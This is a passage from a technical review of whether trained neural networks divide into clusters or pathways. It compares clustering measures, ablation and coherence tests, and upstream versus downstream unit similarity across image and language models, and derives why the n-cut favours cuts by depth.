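| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six networks had p-values of 0.02 or less. But Inception-V3, which looks by far the most clusterable, is barely better than its own shuffles. Filan and colleagues suspect that its n-cut is low because its designers built it in branches, and shuffling the weights leaves the branches in place. Training added about a third of a percentage point to its clusterability. ResNet-50 similarly beats its shuffles by only half a percentage point, although that is dozens of times the spread among the shuffles.

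### How much weight stays inside the clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, ask a more practical question, which is whether someone could study the clusters separately. They take one weight matrix at a time, divide the units on its input side and on its output side into k clusters each, and pair the clusters up. Their score is

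C = (sum of W² over weights inside a cluster) / (sum of W² over all weights).

A score of 1 means that no weight runs between clusters. An arbitrary division into k equal clusters should score about 1/k. In the six-unit network from the previous section, with weights of 0.9 inside the columns and 0.1 between them, C is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Squaring the weights makes this network look more separate than it does by absolute weight, where the share inside the columns is only 0.9.

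For a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. If every weight inside a cluster were one size and every weight between clusters another, a score of 0.6 would mean that the inside weights were only about 22% larger. Golechha and colleagues also tried clustering weights by how similarly training had changed them, which helped a little, but they still call the clusters "highly enmeshed". Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored almost the same with two clusters, 0.601. It scored 0.240 with four clusters (chance is 0.250), 0.211 with five (0.200), 0.161 with six (0.167) and 0.120 with eight (0.125).

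Even the score of 0.6 may overstate how clustered these networks are. The chance level of 1/k is right only for clusters of equal size, and C doesn't penalize unequal ones. If one cluster held 72% of the units on both sides and the other held 28%, evenly spread weights would also give about 0.6. Also, 1/k is the score of an arbitrary division. The algorithm searches for a good one, so it would probably score above 1/k even on shuffled weights.

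However, the chance-level scores are only weak evidence that Pythia has no groups. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on the two sides of the matrix and lists no step for matching the clusters on one side to those on the other. Badly matched clusters would score close to chance, or below it, even if the matrix divided cleanly into groups.

The findings of Filan and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues are compatible, because a network can be more clusterable than chance and still be highly enmeshed. Enough tosses will prove that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, but knowing this barely helps predict the next toss. Similarly, comparing a network with hundreds of shuffled versions can establish beyond reasonable doubt that 50% of its clusters' weight goes to other clusters, instead of the 51% expected by chance. Anyone studying one of those clusters on its own would still have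 to account for that 50%.

The choice of baseline also matters greatly. The pruned MNIST networks kept half of their edge weight inside four clusters, which is twice what an arbitrary division would keep but only about one percentage point more than the shuffles. Casper, Hod and colleagues' 2022 workshop summary of both lines of work, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, calls image networks "often highly clusterable", though "detectably clusterable" would fit these numbers better.

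### Switching clusters off

A cluster could do a distinct job even if half the weight of its connections goes to units outside it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes an early test of this on a perceptron trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning. The researchers divided the network into ten clusters and ablated each cluster's units in one hidden layer at a time. They counted such a group of units as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer, if ablating it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if accuracy fell further than it did for any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Some groups met all three criteria, but many were too small or had too little effect on accuracy.

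They then ablated pairs of important parts from different layers, which comes closer than most of this work to testing for a chain. If removing part X does no further harm once part Y in a later layer is gone, they conjecture that everything X contributes passes through Y. By this test, earlier parts of a cluster did seem to feed later parts of the same cluster.

The test can give the same result even when X and Y aren't connected. In the ideal two-digit network with two separate columns, X could be an early part of the left column and Y a later part of the right. Ablating Y makes the right digit unreadable, which reduces the sum to a guess. Ablating X as well can't make it any worse. The test would wrongly indicate that the left column feeds the right one, when the network just needs both columns for every answer.

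Hod and colleagues ran the single ablations on a larger scale. They used 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for ImageNet networks, split the clusters by layer, and compared each subcluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. They call a subcluster important if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing the random sets does.

Two numbers summarize the comparisons. For the first, they rank each subcluster among its random sets and turn the rank into a percentile p, which runs from 0.025 for a subcluster that does more damage than all 19 sets to 0.975 for one that does less than all of them. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all the subclusters. It should be about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random sets. The second number, the effect measure, is the average of

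2x / (x + μ),

where x is the accuracy lost with the subcluster and μ is the average loss with its random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the subcluster does about 10% more damage.

The two can disagree, because the Fisher statistic depends mostly on the extreme successes. If half the subclusters do more damage than all their random sets and the other half do less than all of theirs, the average of −log 0.025 and −log 0.975 is 1.86, a strong result, even though half the subclusters are remarkably unimportant. A high Fisher statistic therefore shows that the method finds some important groups, but not that most of its groups are important.

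Hod and colleagues built clusters from weights and from activations, and clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbours. The results for two ImageNet networks were:

| Clusters from | VGG-16, Fisher | VGG-16, effect | ResNet18, Fisher | ResNet18, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 2.15 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
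| Activations, whole network | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Activations, layer by layer | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.98 |

All eight Fisher statistics are significantly above chance. In VGG-16 the average subcluster also mattered more than random units. An effect of 1.21 means roughly one and a half times the damage that random units do. In ResNet18 unusually many subclusters were important, but the average one did no more damage than a random set, and perhaps slightly less.

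A group of units can be important without doing a distinct job, since removing units that everything depends on would also do a lot of damage. Damage to some kinds of image but not others would be better evidence of a distinct job. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly each ablation hurt the different classes, and found almost no evidence of this kind. In VGG-16 the damage was spread more evenly over the classes than with random sets, with effects of 0.79 to 0.88. The main exception was a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, where clusters from weights gave a Fisher statistic of 2.12. The effect there was still only 0.41, so a few subclusters were selective but the typical one was much less selective than random units.

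This doesn't rule out distinct jobs of another kind. A group that detects fur or curved edges would help with many classes, so removing it might hurt performance on all of them.

### Images that excite a whole cluster

Hod and colleagues looked for such jobs by testing whether a subcluster's units respond to the same things. They repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to increase the total size of the subcluster's activations, measured before the ReLU. If the units respond to related features, one image should be able to activate them all, and the final total should be higher than for random units. Hod and colleagues call such a subcluster coherent.

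In VGG-16, the totals were roughly 9% to 16% higher than for random sets, depending on how the clusters were formed. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters formed from activations had about twice the total of random sets. Small convolutional networks showed no significant coherence. The optimized images also gave little sign that clusters have class-specific roles. In most conditions, they didn't make the network favour one class more than images for random units did.

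For clusters from activations, this test is a little circular. The algorithm grouped those units because their activations rose and fell together, so it's not surprising that one image can activate them all. The results for clusters from weights are more informative, because the algorithm used no images to find them. In VGG-16, these clusters were about as coherent as the ones from activations.

A cluster of duplicate units could also pass both tests while doing nothing more interesting than a single unit does. Several copies of one edge detector, for example, would be easy to excite together, and ablating all of them would do more damage than ablating one copy and some unrelated units. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think duplication isn't the full explanation. Clusters from activations should pick up more duplicates than clusters from weights, but they didn't reliably score higher.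 And a CIFAR-10 network trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have fewer duplicates, had average importance effects of 0.99 to 1.05, compared with 0.68 to 0.96 for the regularized version. Both arguments are fair, but neither relies on a direct measurement of duplication.

Overall, the four ways of clustering did about equally well. This surprised Hod and colleagues, who had expected methods that used only weights, or only neighbouring layers, to do worse. There are exceptions, such as the much higher coherence of activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 network, but no method was consistently best.

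Clustering a whole network may still add information, because it links units across layers. For example, it might group certain units in layer 3 with certain units in layer 7. Hod and colleagues tested the pieces in each layer separately, so they never tested these links. They say their method identifies neither a group's task nor the relationships between groups.

### Tests on language models

Later studies of language models address the same questions but mostly form their groups in other ways. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) is one of the more encouraging. It divides the units of transformers, the standard design for language models, into "experts", which are groups that a model can switch on separately for different inputs. Units that specialize in one function tended to gather in the same experts, and disturbing those experts significantly affected that function.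 This comes closer to showing that a group has a distinct job than a general drop in accuracy does.

However, the clusters' jobs may not be the ones a person would list. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) describes groups formed by clustering units with similar incoming weights. One group was often active in all eight of the language tasks tested. Another was heavily active on one dataset for recognizing paraphrases and one for judging whether a sentence follows from another, but barely active on a second dataset of each type, so its job doesn't match either type of task.

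*Modularity in Transformers* (2024) reports a "clear but incomplete" match between clusters and the units that matter for particular tasks. But unit importance differed relatively little between trained and random models, and some of the structure may exist before training.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) clustered components of Llama 2 models, each larger than a single unit, by the skills they seemed to support. The clusters had different mixtures of skills, but the mixtures didn't follow standard categories such as memory or social cognition. The researchers then compared training only the cluster that matched a skill with training a random set of components of the same size. Training the matching cluster changed the weights more but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training everything worked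 best. This result is disappointing for the clusters, but it shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where the model already carries out that skill.

Spectral clustering did poorly in one comparison on language models. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the units of Qwen2.5 models into groups that are strongly active on the same texts. They scored each grouping by multiplying the average activation inside the groups by a measure of how balanced the groups' sizes are. With ten groups in the smallest model, spectral clustering of the activations scored 2.8, ordinary k-means 5.7 and their own algorithm 12.0. Their algorithm's higher score means little because it directly maximizes this measure, but spectral clustering also scored below k-means, which doesn't directly maximize it.

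*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a technique for finding networks in brain scans. A model performed badly when the researchers left on only the most essential networks of units, and it improved steadily as they restored others. This shows that the networks contribute, but it is little evidence that each has its own job, because restoring almost any large set of units might help.

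The stronger evidence that clusters do distinct jobs in language models comes from studies that use the units' effects on the output, such as Han and colleagues' disruption tests. Shilov and colleagues found groups of at most 128 units that were both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, but only on 10.3% of the new prompts they tried.

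## Should units be grouped by what drives them or by what they affect?

The activation graph joins units that respond to the same inputs. Han and colleagues judged groups of units by how disrupting them changed a model's answers. These methods can group units differently, though both seem fair ways to find units with the same role. For example, two units can respond to the same pen stroke but push a network towards different digits, or respond to different strokes but push it towards the same digit. Lange and colleagues call two units similar upstream if inputs drive them alike, and similar downstream if they affect the output alike. They clustered the same layers both ways, and the clusters mostly didn't match.

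### Four measures of similarity

Lange and colleagues compare every pair of units in a layer over K test images. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the activation of unit i, h̄ᵢ is its average over the images, y is the list of the network's ten outputs, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Every sum runs over the images.

The upstream measures are activity covariance and input sensitivity:

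S_cov = |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

S_in = |Σ ∇hᵢ · ∇hⱼ| / K

Covariance is large when two units rise and fall together, or when one reliably rises as the other falls. Input sensitivity uses the gradient ∇hᵢ, which lists how much a small change in each pixel would change unit i. The dot product of two units' gradients is large when the same pixels affect both units. The two measures can differ. Detectors for the top bar and the stem of a 7 would covary because the two strokes often appear together, but they would share little input sensitivity because they depend on different pixels.

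The downstream measures are output sensitivity and the loss Hessian:

S_out = |Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ)| / K

S_hess = |Σ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Output sensitivity is large for two units when a small change in either would shift the ten outputs in the same pattern, or in exactly opposite patterns. The Hessian measures how much a small change in one unit would alter the other's effect on the loss. If it is zero, the two units affect the loss independently.

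Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity of two units by √(S(i, i) × S(j, j)), the geometric mean of their similarities to themselves. For covariance, this gives the absolute correlation. Normalizing stops a few highly variable units from dominating the result, but it discards the size of a unit's activity, which may matter. Lange and colleagues therefore keep both versions, for eight measures in all.

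### Clusters that maximize Q

They then look for the clusters with the highest modularity score Q. Unlike the n-cut, which needs a fixed number of clusters, Q can be compared across different numbers. For any division,

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²),

where the sum runs over clusters. To get a_c, add up each unit's similarity to all the others, and take the share of the grand total that belongs to members of cluster c. The other term, e_c, is the share of the grand total that lies between two members of c. If similarity were spread at random, e_c would be about a_c², so Q measures the excess. Putting every unit in one cluster gives 1 − 1 = 0.

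Finding the best division exactly is NP-complete here too. Lange and colleagues first split the layer in two by the sign of each unit's entry in an eigenvector of the table of excess similarities. They keep splitting the pieces as long as Q rises. Then they repeatedly pick a unit at random, calculate Q with that unit in each cluster, and usually move it to the cluster that gives the highest Q. They occasionally make a worse move so that the search doesn't get stuck. The procedure also determines the number of clusters, and in layers of 64 units it rarely produced more than six.

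### Four units that split both ways

A small network shows how the upstream and downstream answers can come apart. It receives two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each of its four hidden units copies one input and passes it to one output:

| Unit | Input | Output | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* + *b* | 1 |
| 2 | *a* | *a* − *b* | 1 |
| 3 | *b* | *a* + *b* | 1 |
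| 4 | *b* | *a* − *b* | −1 |

Suppose *a* and *b* vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Both upstream measures then give a similarity of 1 to the unit pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and 0 to every other pair. Output sensitivity gives 1 to the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), and 0 to the rest. The Hessian gives the same values as output sensitivity if the loss is half the squared error.

| Clusters | Q, upstream | Q, downstream |
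|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0 | 0 |

This layer has a Q of 0.5, the highest possible for two clusters, under either family of measures, so it looks perfectly modular. But the units within each cluster found using one family have no similarity to each other when measured by the other family.

### What 249 digit networks showed

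Lange and colleagues trained 270 perceptrons on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks with each of 30 settings, covering a range of L2 penalties, L1 penalties and dropout rates. They discarded 21 networks that scored below 80% on test images and analyzed the remaining 249. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks.

They had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units, that an L2 penalty would make little difference, that an L1 penalty would raise Q by thinning the connections between groups, and that all the similarity measures would give similar results. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q the most, the L2 penalty also raised it, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect.

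The failure of the fourth prediction matters most for chains. To test the prediction, Lange and colleagues compared the clusters that different measures gave for the same layer of the same network, using a score that runs from near 0 for unrelated clusters to 1 when one set fully predicts the other. On average, upstream measures agreed well with each other, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Normalizing made little difference.

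Two very different divisions can have almost the same Q, so two measures might give different clusters even when their similarities are alike. For the published version of the paper, Lange and colleagues checked this by computing the Q of one measure's clusters with another measure's similarities, as in the table above. The results broadly confirmed the split, which also appeared in networks with 256 units per layer and in networks with five hidden layers.

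Upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, and only when regularization was strong enough, but much of the agreement between downstream measures was already there in untrained networks. This makes sense because in a ReLU network the Hessian can be computed from the curvature of the loss and the same output derivatives used for output sensitivity. The two measures are therefore based on mostly the same quantities even before training, so their agreement is weak evidence that training has organized units by their effects.

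Before training, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are unrelated random numbers, so there is no reason for the two groupings to match. Training slightly increased their agreement, so the mismatch seems to be mostly left over from the random starting weights rather than created by training.

### Why dropout makes clusters

Dropout barely changed the number of clusters, so Q must have risen because units within a cluster became more alike compared with units in different clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout turns groups of units into near-copies, perhaps so that another unit can supply the same information when training switches one off. The effect was strongest for upstream measures, as expected if the copies mainly share what they respond to.

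Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics. They show that, with squared error and dropout on the last hidden layer, training with dropout is on average like training without it but with an extra penalty of

(1 − p)/(2np) × Σ (contribution of a unit to the output)²,

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, n is the number of examples, and the sum runs over units and examples. This penalty rewards copying. If one unit contributes 1 to the output, the squares add up to 1, but if four copies contribute ¼ each, they add up to only 4 × 1/16 = ¼. Zhang and Xu also looked at the weights of networks with 1,000 hidden units. With dropout, the units' incoming weights lined up in a few directions, even when the networks started from a setup in which weights normally stay close to their random starting values.

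A high Q can therefore mean that 64 units are computing what far fewer could, which has little to do with modules in the usual sense. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Dropout had a weaker effect on Q, relative to the two penalties, in the networks with 256 units per layer.

### Using both sides at once

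A researcher can avoid choosing between inputs and effects by requiring a group to share both. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, count a weight as a connection if its size reaches a threshold, and ignore the rest. They then assume that every group in a layer has a typical pattern of connections to the previous layer and another to the next. The probability that a unit belongs to group c is proportional to

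π_c × Π τ_c,i × Π τ′_c,j.

Here π_c is the share of the layer's units in group c. The first product runs over the units i that feed this unit, and τ_c,i is the probability that a connection into group c comes from unit i. The second product does the same for the units j that this unit feeds. The algorithm alternates between estimating which units belong to which group and estimating each group's patterns. It then links two groups in neighbouring layers if enough of the possible connections between their members exist.

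Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data with a known answer. They made three small random networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs, and merged their data into one task with 45 inputs and 45 outputs. They trained a new network on this task, and their method divided it into three separate networks, each running from its own inputs to its own outputs. They then made the task harder by adding links between groups in different networks. The method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven of the twelve possible links. It began to fail at eight, when groups in the same layer shared too many connections to be told apart.

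These are three complete pathways, which clustering units only by what drives them or only by what they affect doesn't give directly. But the merged task makes this easy because its three problems are independent, so units that share inputs also share outputs. The experiment shows that the method can find pathways when the two groupings agree, but gives less evidence about what happens when units that share inputs affect different outputs.

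On real data, the method also found what looks like a pathway. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to predict 18 statistics about Japanese municipalities from 24 others. One group in each hidden layer connected only to part of the input and part of the output. Together, these groups formed a route from the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives to several counts of particular kinds of household. The only evidence for this route is which weights were large, as Watanabe and colleagues did not test what happens when one of the groups is switched off. In a follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) acknowledge that the links between groups change greatly with the threshold for drawing them.

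For the sum-and-difference network, the combined method's single division of the units hides the fact that two divisions fit equally well. The network's four units each have a different combination of input and output, so four groups would leave each unit on its own. With two groups, pairing the units by input fits as well as pairing them by output.

*Co-clustering for directed graphs* (Rohe, Qin and Yu, 2012) presents an algorithm that groups nodes both ways. It works on any graph whose edges have a direction, clustering nodes once by where their incoming edges come from and again by where their outgoing edges go. Comparing the two clusterings shows which nodes are grouped differently in each. In a network of emails among 154 employees of the energy company Enron, two people stood out because they seemed to receive information from one part of the company and pass it to another. An ordinary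 clustering would have put each of them in a single group and hidden this. Such people were exceptions at Enron, but in the digit networks of Lange and colleagues the two groupings differed across whole layers.

### Whether crossing groupings rule out a chain

The following argument about chains is an inference from these results. Lange and colleagues don't make it, and they never test how a cluster in one layer connects to a cluster in the next.

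A module in the middle of a chain needs one main source and one main destination. In the sum-and-difference network, units 1 and 2 have a single source, *a*, but they send half their output to the sum and half to the difference. Units 1 and 3 have a single destination, the sum, but get half their input from *a* and half from *b*. So if we group units by what drives them, the chain splits when we follow it forwards, and if we group them by what they affect, it splits when we follow it back. *Neural Sculpting* groups units by which later units they can reach, and a half share is too small for a link even under the looser threshold it uses. If the two groupings cross like this in any layer, clusters from that layer can't continue a chain, however distinct they are.

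But this network has no chain for the clustering to find. Both outputs need both inputs, so a layer that combines the inputs has to send each one to two places. The crossing groupings describe this correctly.

Recognizing digits is probably similar. A vertical stroke is evidence for a 1 or a 4 and against a 0, so units that detect it should affect several outputs, and each output should depend on units that detect different strokes. Watanabe and colleagues (2018) studied a network that predicted vegetable prices, which shows how this might look across two layers. They measured how much each group changed when they replaced an input with its average, and how much each output changed when they replaced a group's activity with its average. In the first hidden layer, one group used the previous month's prices for all the vegetables, and another also used prices from one and two years earlier.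 In the second, one group mainly affected the prediction for taro, and another mainly affected the predictions for the other vegetables. If the network arranges information by date and then rearranges it by vegetable, no group in the first layer should feed mainly one group in the second.

Crossing would be more surprising in a task with two independent halves. If a network read two digits in separate columns and named each one, units driven by the left digit could affect only the left answer, so the two groupings would have to agree about the columns. They might still disagree about smaller groups inside a column, because units for different strokes of the left digit have different inputs but affect the same answer. Clusters could therefore agree poorly even when a broader division fits both groupings. Lange and colleagues did not use a task of this kind. They say it isn't obvious that MNIST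 has a modular solution, and think the groupings might align better in more structured tasks and larger models.

The mismatch is thus a good explanation for why clusters from neighbouring layers don't line up in ordinary classifiers, where the likely reason is that the computation doesn't follow separate pathways. It is a much weaker explanation for why pathways are missing in tasks that could be solved along separate ones.

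### Inputs and effects in language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison in a transformer. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, for instance, identifies specialized units by how well they predict a function, not by what they affect. Several studies, however, compare inputs and effects for individual parts of a language model.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied Gemma-2 models using sparse autoencoders. These are trained add-ons that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, the researchers found the words that its direction in the model most favours. A feature got a high input score if it was most active on those words, and a high output score if amplifying it made the model more likely to produce them. Across 100 random features from every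 layer, few scored high on both. A layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" scored 0.82 for input but almost 0 for output. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as it might after the word "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output.

Features with high input scores were mainly in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were mainly in the last third. Features in between scored low on both. This faintly resembles the pattern in Lange and colleagues' five-layer networks, where dropout raised upstream Q most in early layers and downstream Q most in later ones. However, Arad and colleagues score features by their relation to particular words, so it isn't surprising that features near the input match the words going in and features near the output match the words coming out. They also score each feature separately,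 which doesn't show whether features with the same inputs have the same effects.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts the units of language models by how their incoming weights relate to their outgoing ones. One of the largest classes, "orthogonal output", contains units that write in a direction unrelated to the ones they read. Knowing what drives one of these units therefore reveals little about what it writes. Still, if a hundred such units all read one direction and all wrote another, they would be grouped together whether they were clustered by input or by output.

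Comparing one unit's effects with another's inputs also risks missing a real connection, which can happen when the two are described in different terms. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the design of GPT-2 small and tested whether what one unit writes matches what a later unit reads. When Oskin described the writing in terms of the model's output vocabulary and the reading in terms of the later unit's own layer, the correlation was −0.02. When both were described in terms of the later unit's layer, it was 0.28, and the real links scored higher than random ones in 76% of cases. Lange and colleagues avoid this problem because all their measures compare the same units within the same layer. A search for chains can't avoid it so easily, since it has to compare units in different layers.

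## Do the usual procedures hide or miss pathways?

Finding a chain requires comparing groups in different layers, which most clustering studies don't do. Some cluster only one layer at a time. Others cluster the whole network but then test each layer's units separately, or only report a score for the whole division. Minimizing the n-cut may also hide pathways, because on a weight graph it tends to divide a network into blocks of neighbouring layers, which splits any pathway that runs through them.

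### What the studies clustered and examined

| Study | What the algorithm clustered | What the researchers examined | Would a chain have shown up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | One layer at a time, by its connections to both neighbouring layers | Links between groups in neighbouring layers, and each group's relation to the inputs and outputs | Yes, as a line of linked groups |
| Filan and colleagues | The whole network | One n-cut for the whole division | No |
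| Hod and colleagues | The whole network, or one layer with its neighbours | One cluster's units in one layer at a time | No |
| Lange and colleagues | One hidden layer at a time | Q, and how well different clusterings of the same layer agree | No |
| Golechha and colleagues | The two sides of one weight matrix | The share of squared weight inside clusters, and accuracy with single clusters on or off | One step at most |

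Two of these groups mention how their methods could cover several layers, but neither tries this on an ordinary trained network. Lange and colleagues note that they could join layers and score them in the same way. Golechha and colleagues explain that a module can span several layers only if the clusters on the output side of one weight matrix match those on the input side of the next.

Only Watanabe and colleagues link groups from layer to layer, and their method finds pathways when the data contain them. In their follow-up study, they ran a similar test with three merged networks, this time with two hidden layers each. Every group they found was related only to the inputs and outputs of one of the three networks. Clustering one layer at a time therefore doesn't have to hide pathways, as long as someone links the groups afterwards.

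None of the five research groups counted the chains in a set of trained networks and found few, and none in the table looked for chains in the large image networks. Chains are therefore rare mostly in the sense that researchers have rarely reported them. The best direct evidence that chains are absent comes from Patil and colleagues, whose unpruned networks with two or three hidden layers showed no significant separation between the two independent halves of a task. But those networks were small, and the test used only the sizes of the weights. When they pruned networks and linked the clusters, they often found complete pathways.

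### Cutting clusters up by layer

Hod and colleagues split their whole-network clusters into subclusters before testing them, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives size as a second reason, since ablating a whole cluster would damage the network too much for the result to be interpretable.

These are good reasons to test the pieces separately, but the results then don't depend on which pieces belong together. Shuffling the cluster numbers in layer 4, so that the units of cluster 7 were labelled cluster 12, would leave every result the same. The tests therefore give no evidence for or against chains, however important or coherent the subclusters are.

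A researcher could also use the cluster numbers by ablating, for example, cluster 7's units in layer 3 and checking whether activity changes more in cluster 7's units in layer 4 than in the rest of that layer. This wouldn't require any new clustering.

### Why the n-cut prefers blocks of layers

None of these papers contains the following derivation, but it uses only the definition of the n-cut and the eigenvectors described earlier.

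Take a network with L equally wide layers and no skip connections, and let w be the total edge weight between each pair of neighbouring layers. There are L − 1 such pairs, and volume counts each edge at both ends, so the total volume is 2(L − 1)w. Cutting the network halfway through its depth severs the edges between one pair of layers, which have a weight of w. Each half has a volume of (L − 1)w and therefore a leak of 1/(L − 1). The n-cut is

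2/(L − 1).

(This is exact when L is even and very close when L is odd and large.)

Now divide the same network into two equal columns, each with a leak of e. The n-cut is 2e, so the columns score better only if

e < 1/(L − 1).

The depth cut scores low because of how the network is built. It severs only the edges at one level, while a division into columns severs some edges at every level. The deeper the network, the smaller the share of its edges that the depth cut severs.

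Spectral clustering is even more biased towards depth than the n-cut. With two clusters, it relies on the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue above 0. If every unit sends the same share e of its edge weight to the other column, the eigenvector that separates the columns has an eigenvalue of 2e. Among the eigenvectors that change only with depth, the smallest eigenvalue above 0 is 1 − cos(π/(L − 1)). The algorithm finds the columns only if 2e is smaller than this.

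| Layers | Columns have the lower n-cut if they leak less than | The algorithm finds the columns if they leak less than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 9.5% |
| 13 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 33 | 3.1% | 0.24% |

If the weights were spread evenly, two columns would leak 50%, so finding two that leak only 15% would be striking. But in a six-layer network, the algorithm would miss them and return the first three layers as one cluster and the last three as the other, even though the columns have the lower n-cut.

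The shuffle baseline doesn't help here. Shuffling the weights between two layers leaves their total unchanged, so a cut by depth gets exactly the same score in every shuffled copy as in the trained network. If the algorithm cuts the trained network and its copies by depth, the trained network will score no better than the copies, whether or not it has columns.

### The failure with two clusters

With two clusters, none of the pruned digit and clothes perceptrons of Filan and colleagues beat all their shuffles, although most did with 4, 7 or 10. The bias towards depth cuts may explain the failure with two. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that isn't too small, but don't explain why two would be too small.

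The scores suggest that the algorithm was cutting by depth. These perceptrons have 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs. If every edge had the same weight, the cheapest depth cut would come just after the first hidden layer. It would sever 65,536 edges and leave volumes of 466,944 and 332,800, for an n-cut of

65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 ≈ 0.34.

The trained networks averaged between 0.312 and 0.333, and their shuffled versions between 0.312 and 0.330. Two columns would have to leak less than 17% to score this well, and shuffled networks are very unlikely to have such columns.

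If the algorithm always made a clean cut between layers, a network and its shuffles would have identical scores. Their averages differ by up to 0.009, probably because the algorithm puts a few units on the other side of the cut. This explanation also doesn't predict one result in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. With two clusters, 18 of the 20 perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. With dropout, they averaged 0.290, compared with 0.308 for the shuffles, so something about the trained weights lowered the n-cut. But two columns would have to leak only 14.5% on average to reach 0.290, so a depth cut with some units moved across it still seems more likely.

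The two-cluster result is therefore very weak evidence against columns. It mainly rules out columns that are almost disconnected from each other.

### More clusters than layers

When there are more clusters than layers, the algorithm has to split some layers between clusters. This makes columns more likely, but the n-cut still tends to favour short clusters. Suppose a network has six equally wide layers with the weights spread evenly. Twelve clusters that each run through all six layers have an n-cut of 11. Twelve clusters that are each two layers deep, with four side by side at each level, have an n-cut of about 10.2.

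The same thing happens if the network consists of two separate columns. Dividing each column into six strips that run its full length gives an n-cut of 10, while dividing it into pieces two layers deep gives about 8.3. The division with the lowest n-cut would therefore break both columns into short pieces with different cluster numbers, and a reader would have to check how the pieces connect to see the columns.

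Choosing the right number of clusters makes a big difference, but nobody knows in advance how many columns to ask for. If this network had twelve real columns and the researcher asked for twelve clusters, the columns would beat regular blocks of two or three layers as long as they leaked less than roughly 70%. Twelve arbitrary columns would leak 92%.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* lists where the units of its Fashion-MNIST network ended up when the researchers divided it into ten clusters, numbered 0 to 9. This is the share of each hidden layer that went to three sets of clusters:

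| Clusters | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 98.6% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, 7, 8 and 9 | 1.5% | 85.2% | 99.5% | 91.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 8.2% |

The main break comes between the first and second hidden layers, where the best-scoring depth cut would be. Clusters 2, 7, 8 and 9 all run from layer 2 to layer 4, but no cluster has a substantial share of both the first and last hidden layers. This is only one network, and it might have had no pathways to find, but a bias towards depth cuts would produce this pattern.

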